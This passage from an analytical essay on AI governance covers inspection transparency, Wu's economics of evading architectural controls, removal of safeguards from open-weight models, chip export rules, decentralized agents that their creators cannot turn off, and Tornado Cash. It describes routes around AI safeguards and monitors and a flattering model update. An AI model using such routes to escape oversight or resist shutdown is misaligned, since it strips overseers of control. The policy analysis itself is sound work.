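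The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether an inspector had weak evidence or had strong evidence it couldn't publish. METR also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

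Inspectors with more access are likely to see more material that a company won't let them publish, but heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Anthropic compared the six METR staff to examiners stationed inside a bank. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR depends on the company's consent. METR can, however, publish much more than bank examiners, whose reports are usually confidential.

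Inspection suits large developers, because publishing their most sensitive details could help attackers or competitors. Inspecting every company that uses a payment agent would be far too expensive. The furniture maker's suppliers would benefit more from a short public explanation of the bank-account rule and the name of someone who can override it.

### How visible are the other levers?

Statutes are easier to see than private code, because a legislature has to publish a law before it can take effect. Lessig adds that US agencies generally have to propose a rule publicly and invite comments before adopting it. But someone who reads the AI Act won't learn which safeguards a particular company chose in order to comply with it. Court judgments give reasons that anyone can read, unlike most settlements.

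Some norms are public too. Anyone can read a website's robots.txt file or compare two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders have much more trouble learning what a company's engineers would refuse to build.

People can download the weights of an open model but can't read rules from them. A company that releases weights isn't necessarily open about other things. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release the weights of their main models, but their average transparency score was about 30. Still, someone who downloads a model can test the same copy as often as they like without asking the developer. A hosted model may start to behave differently, leaving customers no way to test the old version.

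## How is architectural control evaded?

A check controls only what passes through it, so people can often evade it by taking another route, such as running an open model they have downloaded.

Wu (2003) argues in *When Code Isn't Law* that software can regulate people but can also help them escape regulation. Wu compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for places where a law falls short of its purpose and rearranges behavior to exploit them. Wu's main example is music file-sharing. Copyright owners had long enforced their rights against the few companies that could distribute music on a mass scale. File-sharing programs let listeners copy songs directly from one another, which left copyright owners with millions of individuals to pursue. Using the programs also felt like copying a friend's tape, which most people thought was harmless, rather than stealing a CD.

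Wu explains the decision to evade with an example about speeding. Driving at 80 miles per hour is worth $50 to a driver who faces a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that always works removes the risk, and speeding now leaves the driver $10 ahead. In general, evasion pays when

*B* > *C* + *M*

where *B* is the benefit of the forbidden act, *C* is the penalty the evader still expects and *M* is the price of the means of evasion. If the detector is perfect, *C* is zero however large the fine is, and only the detector's price matters.

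Drivers who dislike a speed limit could lobby to raise it, but each would prefer that others pay for the campaign. A radar detector benefits whoever buys it. Wu therefore expects large, disorganized groups to avoid laws they dislike rather than lobby against them, and expects other people to earn money or a reputation by supplying the tools.

This also applies to architecture, except that a classifier that blocks a request seldom imposes a penalty beyond perhaps closing the account, so *C* is already close to zero. Unless a law or an employer adds a penalty, little deters people from evading the control except the expense and effort of finding another route.

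### Ways around the furniture maker's gate

The furniture maker's staff could get around its permission gate without any technical skill. A clerk who finds the approved agent slow might, without meaning any harm, paste an invoice into a personal chatbot account and then pay it through the bank's website. The payment would bypass the gate and would not appear in the company's log.

A manager could also defeat the gate's purpose while leaving it running. The gate escalates payments to a single supplier that total €50,000 or more within 24 hours, so a manager who wants to avoid a review could split a €90,000 order into two payments of €45,000, made two days apart. Wu uses the legal scholar Leo Katz's word *avoision* for behavior that obeys a rule's wording while frustrating its aim. A tax court can treat two transactions as one if the split is a sham, but the gate can do this only if someone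 has programmed it to look for split orders.

The table sorts evasion by what the evader does.

| What the evader does | What the evader leaves behind | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to another provider or country | The old provider's access checks, classifiers and logs | The new provider's checks, and laws that reach across borders |
| Runs an open-weight model | Every check on the developer's servers | Trained dispositions, until someone removes them |
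| Replaces the harness | The old harness's instructions and gates | The developer's classifiers, and limits inside the payment tool |
| Uses an unapproved tool at work | The company's prompt, gate and logs | The bank's checks, and workplace discipline |
| Obeys a rule's wording but defeats its purpose | Nothing, since every check runs as written | A person who reviews the logs, or a court |

People can also defeat a safeguard technically, which is part of the fragility that Grimmelmann saw in software.

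A bank that accepts transfers only to preregistered accounts would still constrain the approved agent, the clerk's chatbot and any new harness, because each has to go through the bank to pay anyone.

### Open-weight models

Developers of closed models usually combine safety training, classifiers and usage policies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that none of these gives reliable assurance once people can download the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can leave it off. Enforcing a usage policy requires someone to detect violations and cut off the violator, and nobody can do either for copies on private computers.

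A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

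Users can also undo a model's safety training, and people have already published thousands of text models modified to remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. One promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering out whole scientific fields seems to make them harder for a model to relearn. One filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, although it discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, didn't work. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

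How much an evader gives up by switching to an open model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap at four months in May.

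The gap seems wider for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests in which leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and found a gap of six to seven months in October. The two results are too close, and their methods too different, to show whether the gap has changed since the summer.

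Raschka's dates also allow a rough estimate of how long safeguards on a hosted model stay useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with its classifiers, on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score, became available for download on November 4, so anyone who wanted a model of roughly Fable 5's general ability without Anthropic's checks had to wait just under five months. The overall scores don't show whether the two models are equally capable in biology or hacking, where the classifiers matter most.

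Many people have good reasons to switch to open models. AISI notes that these models can run privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them. If a hosted model refuses an agency's legitimate questions, the agency could use an open model without depending on the developer's goodwill. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

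### Following chips across borders

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could try to evade the restrictions by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country, or by renting time on someone else's chips there. American rules have targeted both methods.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reminded exporters of this in May 2026, amid questions about Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia. Those companies could still rent the chips instead of buying them. In November, the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that, according to BIS (2026), should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around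 the restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials saw a risk that chips there would be diverted. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this second requirement.

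The restrictions have therefore moved from where a chip goes, to who buys it, to who uses it. Each step closes a route for evasion but requires information that is harder to get. Shipping documents show a chip's destination, but often only a data center's operator knows who is renting its machines, and a customer can hide behind another company. The word "significant" also leaves room for avoision if customers can spread their work across several data centers without anyone adding it up.

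This approach depends on American influence over the chips, and few other governments have such influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes Chinese developers as particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. The rule might delay their next release, but it can't stop people from running models they have already downloaded.

### Systems with nobody in charge

Someone who rents chips abroad still depends on a data center with an owner and a location. Hu and Rong examine *decentralized AI*, which spreads a system across people and computers so that no single organization controls it. They describe six layers, each of which can be more or less centralized.

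| Layer | Centralized version | Decentralized version |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer keeps them | Modified copies circulate online |
| Training | One company's computers | Strangers' computers, working together over the internet |
| Computing power | A known cloud provider | An open market where anyone can rent out a machine |
| Harness | The platform sets it up | Anyone copies and rewrites it, often within hours |
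| Identity | A verified person or company | Nobody traceable |
| Ownership | One owner can stop the system | Many people share control, or nobody has any |

A system can become hard to govern without reaching the right-hand column in every row. An anonymous operator with an open model and rented machines combines three of the layers, and can move to another host if one closes the account.

Hu and Rong distinguish two problems. An *accountability gap* exists when no one can identify a person or company responsible for the system. An *incapacitation gap* exists when taking action against the responsible party doesn't stop the system. Arbel and colleagues' proposed Algorithmic Corporation would help with the first by giving each system an identifiable owner. It wouldn't solve the second, since fining the owner doesn't switch off software that the owner can't control.

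Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents run inside sealed hardware that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. The agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing power and create offspring with slightly different settings. Hu and Rong report five generations so far, and say that the people who launched the system can't inspect the agents, seize their money or turn them off. The agents still need people to buy the tokens they issue and run the machines, so they are less independent than this suggests.

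### Tornado Cash

The best-documented incapacitation gap involves Tornado Cash, a set of non-AI programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that many independent computers maintain. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which obscures who paid whom. Its developers made the core programs impossible for anyone to change, including themselves.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022 because criminals were using it to launder money. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Tornado Cash's programs kept processing transactions throughout.

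The sanctions nevertheless had a large effect. Hu and Rong cite a 2025 study by Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, which found that transaction volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied, while the programs themselves remained intact. They say a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached the same conclusion. Most people use a blockchain through websites, exchanges and other services run by companies that the Treasury can punish.

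In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in imposing the sanctions, because the sanctions law covers property and nobody can own a program that nobody can control. This lack of control had also been an issue in Pertsev's prosecution. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat governance that works by addressing people. The Tornado Cash case supports a weaker conclusion. Punishing the founder didn't stop the code from running, but the Treasury could still try to reduce money laundering by addressing the companies between the code and its users. An AI agent may be more exposed to this kind of pressure than Tornado Cash was, because it needs a steady supply of computing power and usually has to deal with banks, shops or websites to accomplish anything.

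### Could the network enforce the rules?

Hu and Rong propose building rules into a network's protocols, the shared technical standards that determine which actions are valid. Regulators would then deal with network builders, who are fewer and easier to find than the agents' operators.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, would create registers of agents' identities, reputations and verified work. An unregistered agent couldn't build up a reputation or be found by customers through the system. ERC-8183, another draft standard, would hold a payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. A furniture maker who hired a translation agent through such a network wouldn't need to know who owned the agent, because the payment would stay locked until an evaluator approved the translation. But the evaluator would have to be honest, and an agent's operator might register an accomplice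 as the evaluator.

The larger problem is that agents can move to a network without these rules. Hu and Rong acknowledge this and note that Bitcoin mining moved abroad after China banned it in 2021, but they think the problem is manageable because network builders remain addressable.

Whether an agent moves to a network without protocol rules depends on what it would lose. The translation agent's customers want a reputation and a guarantee, so it has a strong reason to stay. A money-laundering agent's customers want neither and would follow it. Protocol rules therefore suit ordinary trade between strangers but work poorly against the agents that most need controlling. They would work better if exchanges and banks refused money from networks without such rules, but that would bring back the intermediaries and the law that the protocol was supposed to replace. It would also give whoever approves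 networks the kind of power that led Hu and Rong to set conditions for legitimacy.

### Does control have to be perfect?

Defenders of architectural control can reply that it is useful if it changes what most people do. Locks don't stop every burglar, and the sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash even though its code kept running. In Wu's terms, raising *M* deters everyone whose expected benefit is smaller than the new *M*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about open-weight models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can't recall copies that people already have, but taking a model down still creates a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers.

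Suppose 1,000 people would use a model for invoice fraud, stealing €48,000 each, and a safeguard deters 990 of them. Losses fall from €48 million to €480,000, so the safeguard is a success even though ten people get past it.

The same success rate is much less comforting if one person can do enormous harm. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If only ten get past the safeguard, the chance falls to about 1 percent, which is much lower but still alarming. The people who get past a safeguard also tend to be the most determined and skilled. If each of the ten had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be about 18 percent.

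Hacking may be moving into this second category. A report in Epoch AI's collection describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that the alliance accepts governments can no longer keep AI's offensive hacking abilities from malicious users.

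A control that people will eventually evade can still gain time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, but it helps only if they use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a restriction gains time should name the groups it affects, list the other ways each group could get the same capability, and state which protections will be ready and when. Withholding a model may delay the wrong group if criminals already have a substitute and hospitals don't.

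How much a temporary restriction helps depends on what defenders can do before it ends. Restricting a hacking model for five months makes sense if software companies use that time to fix flaws and customers install the fixes. A restriction of the same length accomplishes much less against a biological threat for which no vaccine or detection system could be ready in time. In that case, keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models' training data may matter more than any check on a hosted model.

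### How people evade the other levers

People can get around a hosted model's training by rewording a request or switching to a different model. Developers' standards vary enough to make switching worthwhile. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. With open weights, removing the training takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Everyone else can download the result, so evasion takes them almost no effort, as it did for music listeners once programmers had written file-sharing software.

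Liability is harder to evade on a large scale than architectural control, because each defendant has to find its own way out. A company can keep too few assets to pay damages, operate from a country where judgments are hard to enforce, or hide its connection to an agent. It can also practice avoision, for example by forbidding a risky use in its terms while its salespeople encourage it. But a judge can look past the wording, and the injured person has a reason to keep searching for whoever was responsible. By contrast, when a classifier blocks someone who then gets the answer from another model, there may be no victim yet, and no one else may know about the evasion.

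Norms are the easiest control to evade for anyone whose identity is unknown, which is why crawlers that hide their operators so often ignore robots.txt. A well-known company can't hide as easily, but it can reinterpret or rewrite a promise, and its customers can move to a competitor that never made one. Evasion would be harder still for the furniture maker's clerks, because the colleagues who expect them to phone a supplier about changed bank details sit in the same office and can hear whether they call.
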